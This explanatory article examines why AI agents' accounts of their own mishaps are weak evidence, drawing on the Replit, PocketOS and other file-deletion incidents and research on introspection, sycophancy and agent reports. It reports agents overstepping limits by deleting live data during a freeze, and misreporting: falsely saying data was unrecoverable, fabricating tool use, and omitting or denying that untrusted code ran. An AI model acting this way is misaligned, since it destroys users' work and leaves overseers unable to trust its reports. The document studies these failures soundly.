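# Why asking an AI agent about its own mishap yields unreliable evidence

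## What do AI agents say when they are asked why they failed?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It runs commands, edits files or queries a database, reads the results, and uses them to choose its next step. People now give agents access to live systems, and occasionally an agent deletes something it should have left alone. The user then tends to ask it what happened and why, as they would ask a colleague. The agent answers at once, usually in good prose and with an apology, and its answer often ends up in the news. Anything a model states about its own actions, reasons or internal states is a self-report. A fluent self-report is not necessarily good evidence about a mishap. A case in July 2025 brought wide public attention to the question of how far self-reports can be trusted.

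### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds an app that the user describes in ordinary language. By then he had been working with the agent for nine days, and the app's database of executive contacts was also on the platform, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive reproduced in a University of Alicante blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day Lemkin was complaining of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data. He had also made the agent write an apology email, which struck him as a mix of lies and half-truths.

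Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent was to change nothing, and a file in the project forbade further changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database. He asked whether it had done so without permission during the freeze, and the agent replied that it had. It said that records on 1,206 executives and some 1,196 companies were lost, and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". When Lemkin pressed it for a reason, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Fortune reported the panic as a response to empty queries, which are requests for data that return nothing. In Analytics India Magazine's version, taken from Lemkin's screenshots, the agent had "panicked" after seeing an empty database and had assumed that its command would be safe. Lemkin also asked it to grade the disaster,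 and it gave itself 95 out of 100.

Then came the matter of getting the data back. Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the data; LatestLY quotes his posts on the exchange. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. It ought to have worked: The Stack pointed to Replit's own quick-start documentation, under which a rollback reverts the whole development environment, database changes included. (Accounts differ on who did the restoring. Fortune credits Lemkin, the interview credits Replit.)

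Lemkin posted screenshots of the chat as evidence of the agent's side of the story. A chat differs from a log, which the surrounding software writes as the agent acts, recording each action and its result. The model has no control over the log's wording, but it composed the answers to Lemkin itself, after the event. It drew on its context, meaning all the text available to it at that moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, any remaining command output, and the angry user's questions. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. The press had, and printed, the agent's explanation from after the deletion. A chain of thought from just before the deletion would have been better evidence, though it still wouldn't have proved a cause.

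Replit's documentation lists the AI's conversation context among the things a rollback discards. An agent asked to explain a deletion after a successful rollback may therefore have no trace of the deletion in its context.

### Four questions in one

Lemkin's exchange with the agent covered four separate questions: what the agent did, what it knew, why it acted, and what anyone could still undo. The agent answered them all in the same confident tone, but the answers differed greatly in how far anyone could check them.

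| Question | The Replit agent's answer | What could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | It deleted live records during the freeze | The database and the log of commands | Replit's chief executive confirmed a deletion |
| What did it know? | It had explicit instructions and violated them | The context, for whether the instructions were there; no record for whether they had any effect | The rule existed; the rest is open |
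| Why did it act? | It met empty results and "panicked" | The log, for the empty results; no record for the panic | Open |
| What can anyone undo? | Nothing | The documentation, or simply trying | False |

The agent described its actions fairly accurately. Amjad Masad, the chief executive, wrote publicly that it had deleted data from the production database, which is the database a live app runs on. The agent also gave specific figures for the lost records, and these provided some information because Lemkin had not put them in his question. Its "yes" provided less, because Lemkin's question already contained the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the agent had only to agree. The agent also embellished its account, writing that it had destroyed "months of work" when Lemkin had been working with it for nine days. The contacts may have taken longer than that to collect, but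 it is hard to see how the agent could have known.

Claims about what the agent knew are harder to check. "Knew" can mean that the text of the freeze was in the context when the agent ran its command, or that the model took the freeze into account and overrode it. A saved copy of the context would settle only the first. The agent's admission that it had violated explicit instructions reads like a claim of the second kind. But Lemkin had just mentioned the freeze in his question, so the model could have written the same sentence even if the freeze had not influenced its command at all.

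The agent's stated reason can be partly checked, because a log would show whether its queries came back empty before the deletion. No log entry would show whether it panicked. The version in Analytics India Magazine combines two explanations, that the agent "panicked" and that it assumed its command would be safe. The agent could have made that assumption without panicking, if it saw an empty database and wrongly concluded that there was nothing in it to lose. A clearer warning about which database the agent was connected to might have prevented that inference, but it is harder to say what would prevent a panic. The published exchange does not establish which explanation is correct.

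The agent was wrong about recovery, the last of the four points and the easiest to check. The answer was in the documentation, and a single rollback attempt would have tested it.

### Three later cases

PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane (2026) describes how the agent made a single call to the company's infrastructure provider, Railway, that erased the database and the backups stored alongside it in nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a list of the safety rules it had broken, which he called a confession.

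HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane's finding that the list was consistent with the published wording of Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions that Cursor gives the model) and with PocketOS's own project rules. So the rules were real, and this part of the confession is better supported than anything the Replit agent wrote about rollbacks. But the match shows only that the agent could recognize afterwards that its action conflicted with its instructions. It doesn't show whether the rules had any influence before the deletion, or why they failed to stop it.

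In the rest of the story, the agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026) repeated this account with a warning that some of the details came from the chatbot itself. The deletion shows, without relying on the chatbot, that the token gave enough access to destroy a production volume, which Crane's company had not realised, and that deleting the volume also deleted the recent backups. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

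In the September 2026 case, by contrast, the record contains little from the agent but a good deal about the mechanism. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds. The agent itself alerted the developer after the damage was done. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, quotes the message in Russian. It told the developer, by name, to stop and read, and added "I broke something". That was true, and the quoted part of the message gives no motive.

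The developer identified the cause in his own analysis. He had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted files there, leaving the junctions themselves in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer took the remaining 48,218 to be live files. The script also deleted files in the folder that held the project's local version history, and he had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

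This is a far better explanation than "I panicked" because it identifies which operation went wrong and what it acted on, and anyone with a Windows machine could test it on dummy folders. But the evidence for it is weak. The whole account comes from one developer's post, which had already disappeared from Reddit when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The log, too, came from a script that the agent had written. A record from the operating system would be stronger evidence, though even a script's running count differs in kind from an account that a model composes afterwards.

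In the last case, almost nothing is established beyond the loss and recovery of the files. On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message from Claude, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) gives in Polish translation. Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, and that restoring them was impossible. It also mentioned that it had found one wrong citation. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes another line, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Just before that line, Claude wrote "You're right to be angry", which suggests that Baude had already told the agent he was angry.

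Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, so the statement that they were beyond recovery was false, as it had been at Replit. At most, the agent could not recover them with the tools it had. As for the carelessness, Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude was using or how it reached his files. Cross lists a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools and overly broad permissions as possible causes. "Carelessness" does not help to choose among these, and the word is wrong if the cause was a bug in the tools.

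An agent's explanation need not be this empty. The programmer Simon Willison posted an example in December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. In the message that Willison (2025) reproduces, Claude had the user's log to work from and pointed to a line in it:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first part of the command deletes everything in the folders that follow, without asking for confirmation. The last item, `~/`, stands for the user's entire home directory. If the user finds that line in the log, they know what destroyed the files, whether or not they trust Claude's explanation. Claude also said that the earlier Claude Code session had included the home directory "accidentally". That goes beyond the log, because the command shows what the agent deleted but not how `~/` got into the list.

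### What believing the answer costs

An agent's wrong answer most directly harms the person who asked. Lemkin believed, at least at first, the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible, and he announced publicly that the database could not be restored. A user who doesn't check further would start rebuilding by hand a database that a built-in function could restore. Because a Replit rollback discards every change made after the saved state, the longer the user spends rebuilding, the more work they lose when they discover the rollback and use it. Baude's agent made the same kind of mistake, and a professor who didn't think to check Dropbox might have started rewriting a year of lectures.

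Lemkin drew the lesson himself. He told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, and would have found it to be wrong. Benj Edwards, in an August 2025 article for Ars Technica that Wired republished, used the rollback episode as a leading example of why people should not ask chatbots to explain their own mistakes. (There is an unhappy sequel: Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that Edwards was later fired for publishing AI-hallucinated quotes in a story about a rogue agent. The facts of the rollback do not depend on his article, since they rest on Lemkin's posts and Replit's documentation.)

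News outlets can also repeat an agent's false answers as fact. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed and that the AI's "own logs" confirmed this. The deletion was reversible, so no log can have confirmed that claim. The magazine had Lemkin's screenshots and seems to have mistaken the agent's chat messages for a log, which made it look as if an independent record supported the agent's account.

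An agent's stated motives spread even more readily than its false factual claims, perhaps because nobody can refute them. SFist (2025) reported the panic of Replit's agent as fact, using "panics" in a headline without quotation marks. In their headlines, Fortune described the agent as apologising and Tom's Hardware described it as admitting an error of judgment. None of the three headlines mentioned that the agent could reach the production database while doing development work, which readers would need to know to avoid the same accident. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article asked why the AI had access to production in the first place.

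Replit could fix the fault without learning the agent's motive, and knowing the motive alone would not have been enough to work out what to fix. Masad announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. The separation would have protected Lemkin's data whether the agent had panicked, drawn a wrong inference or done something we have no everyday word for.

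Crane's post shows how easily an AI's confession draws attention, even from someone who knows that other causes matter more. He wrote that the real story was systemic failures at two vendors, and he played down the "surface story" of an AI that deleted some data. Yet his title ends with the confession, and HotHardware built its headline on it too. According to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, Railway greatly amplified the damage by wiping the backups after the main database, which is something the owner of a similar system can change right away.

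Apologies do a related kind of harm. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots lack the linguistic and moral agency needed for a morally serious apology. Even if one doesn't fully accept that argument, such apologies cause a practical problem. "I deleted your files through my own carelessness" makes the agent seem like the responsible party, when the people who can change the permissions, defaults and backups are the vendor's staff or the user.

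Some outlets let the agent's wording replace an account of what went wrong, sometimes within a single headline. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, from August 2026, gives the agent's explanation as "Sorry, typo" and then states that the tool mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. A typo is a slip in writing a path, while mistaking one directory for another is a false belief about what the path contains. The headline includes both explanations, so a developer who wanted to prevent a repeat would have to find out which was correct.

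After an AI coding agent deleted 48,000 files, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, put the agent's words and its apology in the headline. A day later, SC Media UK covered the same incident but gave the cause in its headline instead, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The outlet worked from TechRadar's reporting and had no better access to the facts, but a developer who reads only its headline knows to look for junctions before letting a script clear a folder.

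## Where does the agent's answer come from?

A language model writes its account of a mishap the same way it writes everything else. Suppose an agent has just deleted a folder, and the user asks, "why did you do that?" The software around the model adds the question to the end of the transcript, which records the session's text, commands and results, and sends all of it to the model as context. The model does nothing between requests, and it has no memory of the episode beyond what the software supplies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless", so a conversation carries over between requests only if the developer's software resends the earlier text or has OpenAI's servers do so.

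The model takes in this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "I", the next token might begin the word "deleted", "apologise" or "panicked". If the result is "panicked", the model then continues a text in which the agent panicked, and it will tend to add details that fit.

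Write *e* for the explanation. Then

$$e \sim p(e \mid \text{transcript}, \text{question})$$

which means that the software draws *e* from the probabilities the model assigns to possible explanations, given the transcript and the question. The cause of the deletion does not appear in this expression. If the cause left a mark in the transcript, such as a wrong path in a command, the explanation can pick it up. Otherwise nothing in the procedure requires *e* to depend on it.

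Two models could issue the same deletion command in identical sessions for different reasons, one because the folder was named `temp_old` and the other because a line in a README file mentioned clearing up old data. If both then blamed the folder's name, one would be wrong, even though their transcripts were identical. Someone could also give the second model the first model's transcript and ask, "Why did you do that?" The second model would probably answer in the first person about a command it never issued, and its answer might be much the same as the first model's.

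*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, August 2026) describes a similar situation, in which 19 models answered simple factual questions while software secretly altered their answers. Whenever a model wrote the word "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "rowboat", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Fewer than one reply in a thousand mentioned a substitution. When a model did try to explain the odd word, it typically attributed it to a typo, a joke of its own, or an error in the user's question. After the software inserted "Rowboat" into one model's answer about how many days there are in a week, the model explained that it had meant to write "That's all!" and added "My mistake!"

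Cetoli tested only fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, and most of the altered replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often a leading model would do this. A typo is also a sensible guess, because typos are much more common than researchers altering a sentence partway through. But any reader of the text could have made the same guess, and being the writer gave the model no evident advantage.

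### What the model can still reach

Some writers conclude that an AI's explanation of itself is worthless. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, written for a general audience in ChatGPT's first months, held that the explanation has "nothing to do with the process that generated the original result". *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues more carefully that models lack access to the internal processes behind their outputs, because a self-explanation comes from the same process as any other prediction and that process receives no information about itself. How these networks handle earlier text complicates this argument.

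Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. From the hidden state *h* of a token the layer derives two further lists, a key and a value:

$$k = W_K h, \qquad v = W_V h$$

Here the two *W*s are matrices the model learned in training. In a process called attention, the model compares each later token with the keys of all the earlier ones and combines their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. The software stores the keys and values because recomputing them for each new token would be slow. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes this store, the key-value cache, and the initial phase in which the model computes keys and values for a whole input at once.

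When a model is writing "I deleted the folder because", its attention can reach numbers it computed while writing the deletion command, some of which helped produce that command. The user's question doesn't overwrite them. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes mathematically how the hidden states at one position stay the same whatever tokens arrive later, and how the cache, an exact internal state, carries the whole past input forward.

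*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that the cache carries no information beyond the model's hidden states, which follow from the text and the model's weights. If the software discards the cache and gives the same model the same full text, the model will compute the same numbers again, apart from rounding. The formula above therefore still holds. The original model nevertheless differs from any other reader of the transcript, because it recreates the hidden states that were at work when it acted, and its answer could in principle draw on them. Another model computes its own hidden states, which may have little to do with why the first one acted.

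Even then, the model can't access the last layer's output, from which it computed its probabilities, because no later layer reads that output and so it isn't cached. If two commands were about equally likely, a random draw decided between them. Only the result of the draw remains, and there is no further reason why one command was chosen over the other.

Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore overstate the case if they mean that the network has no path from the old computation to the new answer. They may still be right about how models use that path. A model learns to use its earlier states only to the extent that doing so helps it predict text or earn reward during training, and ordinary training does little to encourage using them to give an accurate account of itself. The explanations in its training text describe how people reached their conclusions. People who rate its answers can't see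 its hidden states, so they can't mark it down for misreporting them. Experiments on introspection can test whether some models learn to report these states accurately anyway.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In one small case, researchers could compare a model's explanation with the computation it described. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3+5+1=9).

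To see what the model had in fact done, they built a partial stand-in for the network out of "features", components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. Then they traced which features fed into which on the way to "95". The trace shows two routes working in parallel:

- The rough route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
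- The exact route deals only with the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5.

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The stated method is a correct way to do the sum, and it partly matches what the model did, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, using something like a memorised table. But no step in the trace corresponds to carrying the 1, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate, which was one of the two results the model combined.

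Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what goes on in the model. The trace therefore can't rule out a carry in the part of the network it misses. But the researchers also tested the feature for adding 6 and 9 by intervening on it. This feature is also active when the model predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Evidence that changing a component changes the answer as predicted is much stronger than the model's own account.

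They explain the mismatch by proposing that the model learned to add and to explain addition from different sources. Training adjusted the weights until the model got sums right, by whatever internal method worked. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of the same research for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain sums by simulating explanations written by people, who describe carrying the 1. Nothing required the model's explanation to match its method.

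The transcript in this case contained only the question and "95", with no written working in between. Someone reading it would have had to guess the method, and would have guessed the one taught in school. The model gave the same answer, even though the hidden states that had produced 95 were only a few tokens back, within reach of attention. This one sum in one small model from 2024 shows that a model can have such access and still give the textbook account, but it doesn't prove that models never use the access. "I panicked" may be the same kind of answer, since a person might write it after deleting a database, but nobody has traced what happened inside Replit's agent.

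### When the earlier text is gone

Even this limited access depends on the earlier text still being in the context. A model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent's session may run for hours, so the software often shortens the earlier text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a feature called compaction, which summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. If a summary describes a disastrous deletion as "cleaned up old files", the model will start from that phrase when the user asks about the deletion, because the original commands and the hidden states that went with them are no longer available.

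| What happened before the question | What the model has to work from |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same model, full text | The text, and the same hidden states, stored or rebuilt |
| The user closed the session and resumed it | The same, provided the software reloads the full text |
| The software summarised the older part | The summary's wording for everything in that part |
| The software dropped earlier reasoning | Actions and results, with hidden states rebuilt as if the reasoning had never existed |
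| Another model took over | The text, often without the reasoning, and hidden states of its own |

The loss of reasoning matters most for a question about motives, because if an agent ever put its reason for a command into words, it probably did so in its chain of thought. For a long time, software usually discarded this text after each turn, which is everything the model does between one user message and the next. An agent may issue dozens of commands within a single turn, with its reasoning in place throughout. When the user then asks "why did you do that?", the question begins a new turn. On older Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a new user message causes the software to strip out all the earlier reasoning, including the text most likely to contain the reason the user is asking about.

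OpenAI's models worked in a similar way. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes how OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so in the tests. Asked for a large prime number, it gave one that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out the error, it blamed a copying mistake. It also claimed to have done calculations on its own laptop. Transluce suggested that one cause of these fabrications is that users who ask o3 how it reached an answer are often asking about reasoning the model no longer has.

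That is plausible, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* confirms that the standard arrangement discarded reasoning from previous turns. But Transluce offered it as one hypothesis among several. The researchers found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other models, which fits the hypothesis, but the two groups also differ in their training. They couldn't test it by giving o3 its reasoning back, because OpenAI keeps that text hidden. Missing reasoning would also explain only why o3 didn't know what it had done, not why it described a laptop instead of admitting that it didn't know.

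An experiment on other models in Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, bears on the hypothesis. Fifteen models each compared two chatbot replies, chose the better one and gave their reasons. The experimenter then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other reply, and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine of the models almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. In a second version, the models stated their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then accepted the claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, even though its actual choice was still in the transcript.

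Wu left out reasons that the model would have written in its visible answer, which is not quite the same as discarding a hidden chain of thought. Missing reasons can make a model much easier to mislead about its own past, but not always. The effect was significant in four of the fifteen models, while six rejected the claim almost every time in both versions and one changed in the opposite direction.

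The companies have since changed their practice, though not uniformly. By November 2026, Anthropic's default was to keep reasoning from all earlier turns on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and all of its newest models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a June 2026 version covering GPT-5.5, still describes the model as keeping its reasoning through a run of tool calls but losing it between turns. OpenAI now also offers developers a setting that makes reasoning from earlier turns available, but OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, lists it as working only with GPT-5.6 and newer. According to *Thought signatures*, Google asks developers who use its Gemini models to send back an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning with each new turn. Fireworks AI, which hosts models with downloadable weights, describes an arrangement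 in which reasoning lasts through the steps of one turn and starts afresh in the next.

Users can also lose the reasoning by accident. A Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other Claude models, so switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 mid-conversation drops it. On several of the newest models, changing accounts drops it too. If a developer's software edits an earlier part of the conversation, some models will refuse the request unless the developer has opted to have them answer without the affected reasoning.

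Whether a model remembers its reasoning in a particular incident depends on the settings. PocketOS's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which keeps earlier reasoning by default but writes none unless the developer turns that function on. So whether the agent had any reasoning to consult when it wrote its confession to Crane depended on how Cursor had set it up.

Even when the reasoning stays in the agent's context, the user may not be able to read it. Anthropic shows developers a summary written by a different model, and on its newest models it shows the summary only if they ask for it. On several of these models, an attempt to get the internal reasoning into the reply may be refused. A user may therefore have no way to compare the agent's explanation with the reasoning in its context.

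### Why the answer is so contrite

Agents answer like guilty employees partly because their training text is full of people accounting for their mistakes, in incident reports, apologies to customers and forum posts about wiping the wrong server. People in those texts panic, rush, misread and forget to check. A model that has learned to continue such text is likely to give the same explanations when asked "why did you delete it?", just as it is likely to describe carrying the 1 when asked how it did a sum.

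A later stage of training adds to this. Developers collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) summarises a long line of research showing that people, and the models used in place of human raters, give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. An angry user who asks about a deletion has usually already claimed that the agent did it and shouldn't have, so the agreeable answer is to confess. For example, Lemkin's question to the Replit agent already included most of what the agent then confessed.

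The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* gives an extreme example of this. ChatGPT was told that, in a conversation a month earlier, it had urged a company to hire a giraffe as chief executive. It apologized, although no such conversation had taken place and the complaint was the only evidence of one in the context.

More systematic evidence shows that false confession varies a great deal from model to model. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test in which ordinary models answered questions about bad habits they hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four of these habits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two of Alibaba's newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. These figures are rough because there were only 40 questions per habit. A few of the confessions to inventing citations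 may also have been true, since language models sometimes do this without special training. Still, the difference is large enough that confessions from different models shouldn't carry the same weight.

A model that resists a false claim may also still give in to pressure. In another part of the experiment, Wu correctly stated which reply the model had preferred and then pressed it to change its mind. Among the thirteen models with clean results, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Several of these models had firmly corrected the experimenter when he calmly misstated their choice, so they were able to find it in the transcript. Wu's models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and they were giving up an opinion about chatbot replies rather than confessing to a misdeed, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a current agent questioned about a deletion. Still, the result suggests that a model's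 first answer to a calm question is better evidence than what it concedes after repeated angry ones.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that models also revise their answers toward positions that the context attributes to sources other than the user, especially sources presented as reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. The paper therefore treats sycophancy about facts as one case of giving too much weight to whatever the context contains. An agent's context could include a misleading error message, or a colleague's theory of the accident that the user pastes into the chat.

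Conversely, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer when the prompt displays it as their own. When the researchers told a model that the same answer came from a different model, the bias disappeared. An agent may therefore defend its actions when questioned mildly and disown them when questioned harshly, even if the log is the same. The rate of false reports also varies with the situation. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), agents that had broken a rule despite having read the decisive fact gave a false report in 70% of cases when a request for permission followed the action, and in 8% otherwise.

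## How accurately do agents report what they did?

A log can show whether an agent ran a command, so reports of actions are much easier to test than reports of motives. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which usually end a job with a short message about what they did. Some developers publish their full sessions with these agents, so researchers can compare the message with the record.

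### What a closing report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers agreed to contribute to. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

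A language model first split each closing report into separate claims, such as "fixed the parser". Software then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using file names and commands where it could and a language model's judgment where it couldn't. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

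Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent takes ten actions. It reads three files, edits `dates.py`, runs the tests, which fail, edits `dates.py` again, deletes a cache folder, changes a settings file, runs the tests again, which pass, and commits the change. It then reports, "I fixed the date bug in `dates.py`. All tests pass, and I've committed the change." The three claims match three of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

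Everything in that report is true. The user doesn't need to know about the three file reads, but might well want to know about the deleted folder and the changed settings. The formula counts all of these omissions equally. If the agent had mentioned the deletion and left out the commit, the omission score would still have been 0.7.

In the 5,115 real sessions with both a usable report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. Most of this omission follows from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as a mention of one edit. Four claims therefore leave at least 55 of 59 actions unmatched, an omission of 0.93. A short summary has to leave out most actions, and a user who wants the full list can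 read the log.

The average therefore can't show whether agents leave out what matters. A separate figure for the 1,148 commands in the data that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletions, would be more useful to someone worried about a mishap. The average does show that an action's absence from a closing report is almost no evidence that the agent didn't take it.

The second measure, recoverability, has much the same problem. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, choosing from six: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising the work, and other. The researchers scored this list against the log with

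$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{r+n}$$

where *r* is the number of actions in the reconstruction, *n* is the number in the log and *m* is the number the two have in common, counted by type. For the date bug, a reader would infer one edit and two commands. All three are right, and the score is 6/13, or 0.46. The real reports averaged 0.202. But the model had instructions not to pad its list with likely guesses, and four correct guesses against 59 actions would score only 0.13. Even a perfect score would reveal how many files the agent had changed and not which ones.

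### Reports that drift towards the plan

The third measure concerns what happens when an agent announces a plan and then does something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types and defined

$$C(R,X) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|}, \qquad \text{repair} = C(R,P) - C(R,L)$$

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *C* is the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan or the log, whichever it is compared with. Repair is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches what the agent did.

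Say an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it made the edit and that the tests pass. Both reported steps match the plan, so *C(R,P)* is 1. Only the edit matches the log, so *C(R,L)* is 0.5, and repair is 0.5.

Reports didn't generally favour the plan. Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value. But reports favoured the plan more as the agent departed further from it. The researchers call this departure divergence, and measured it as the share of planned steps that were missing from the log or out of order. Repair rose by 0.771 for each unit of divergence, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.548.

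Some of this rise comes from the definitions. Repair can be positive only when execution departs from the plan, because if an agent carries out every planned step in order, whatever part of the report fits the plan also fits the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this constraint. Comparing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the correlation remains.

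Still, one might expect a model's report to drift towards its plan, because its context contains the plan in ready-made sentences, while the actions are scattered through pages of command output. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention two possible explanations, a habit of summarising from the plan and training towards coherent stories, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

The researchers also tried to count false claims but couldn't get a reliable figure. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching couldn't place, and a person then judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person accepted 36%. Their agreement was 0.185 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the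 model's figure for false claims. The person's figure isn't an error rate for whole reports either, because the sample contained only the harder claims. The study therefore shows that reports give little detail, but not how often they are false. It also looked at routine closing messages, and an agent may answer differently when someone asks it about a missing database.

### When the omission matters

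A smaller experiment tested whether agents mention something the user would clearly want to know. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave 15 models a simple data-processing job in an isolated workspace that also contained a file of untrusted code. Ordinary steps in the job could run this code. It only created a harmless marker file, but the agents could find that out only by reading the code. A monitor that the agents could not access recorded every change to the files, so the researchers knew whether the code had run and how many times.

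The code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. In 49 of those, the final report didn't mention the problem. The other 13 reports did mention it, but three of them stated that the code hadn't run. In those three trials, the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

Failure to notice the risk explains only some of the omissions. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent wrote something during the session that showed it was aware of the risk, such as a note that the file did something extra or looked suspicious. At least 33 agents therefore noted the risk in their own transcript but left it out of the report. Nobody had asked them about security, and a model summarising a data job may treat a suspicious file as irrelevant, though a user would probably consider it relevant.

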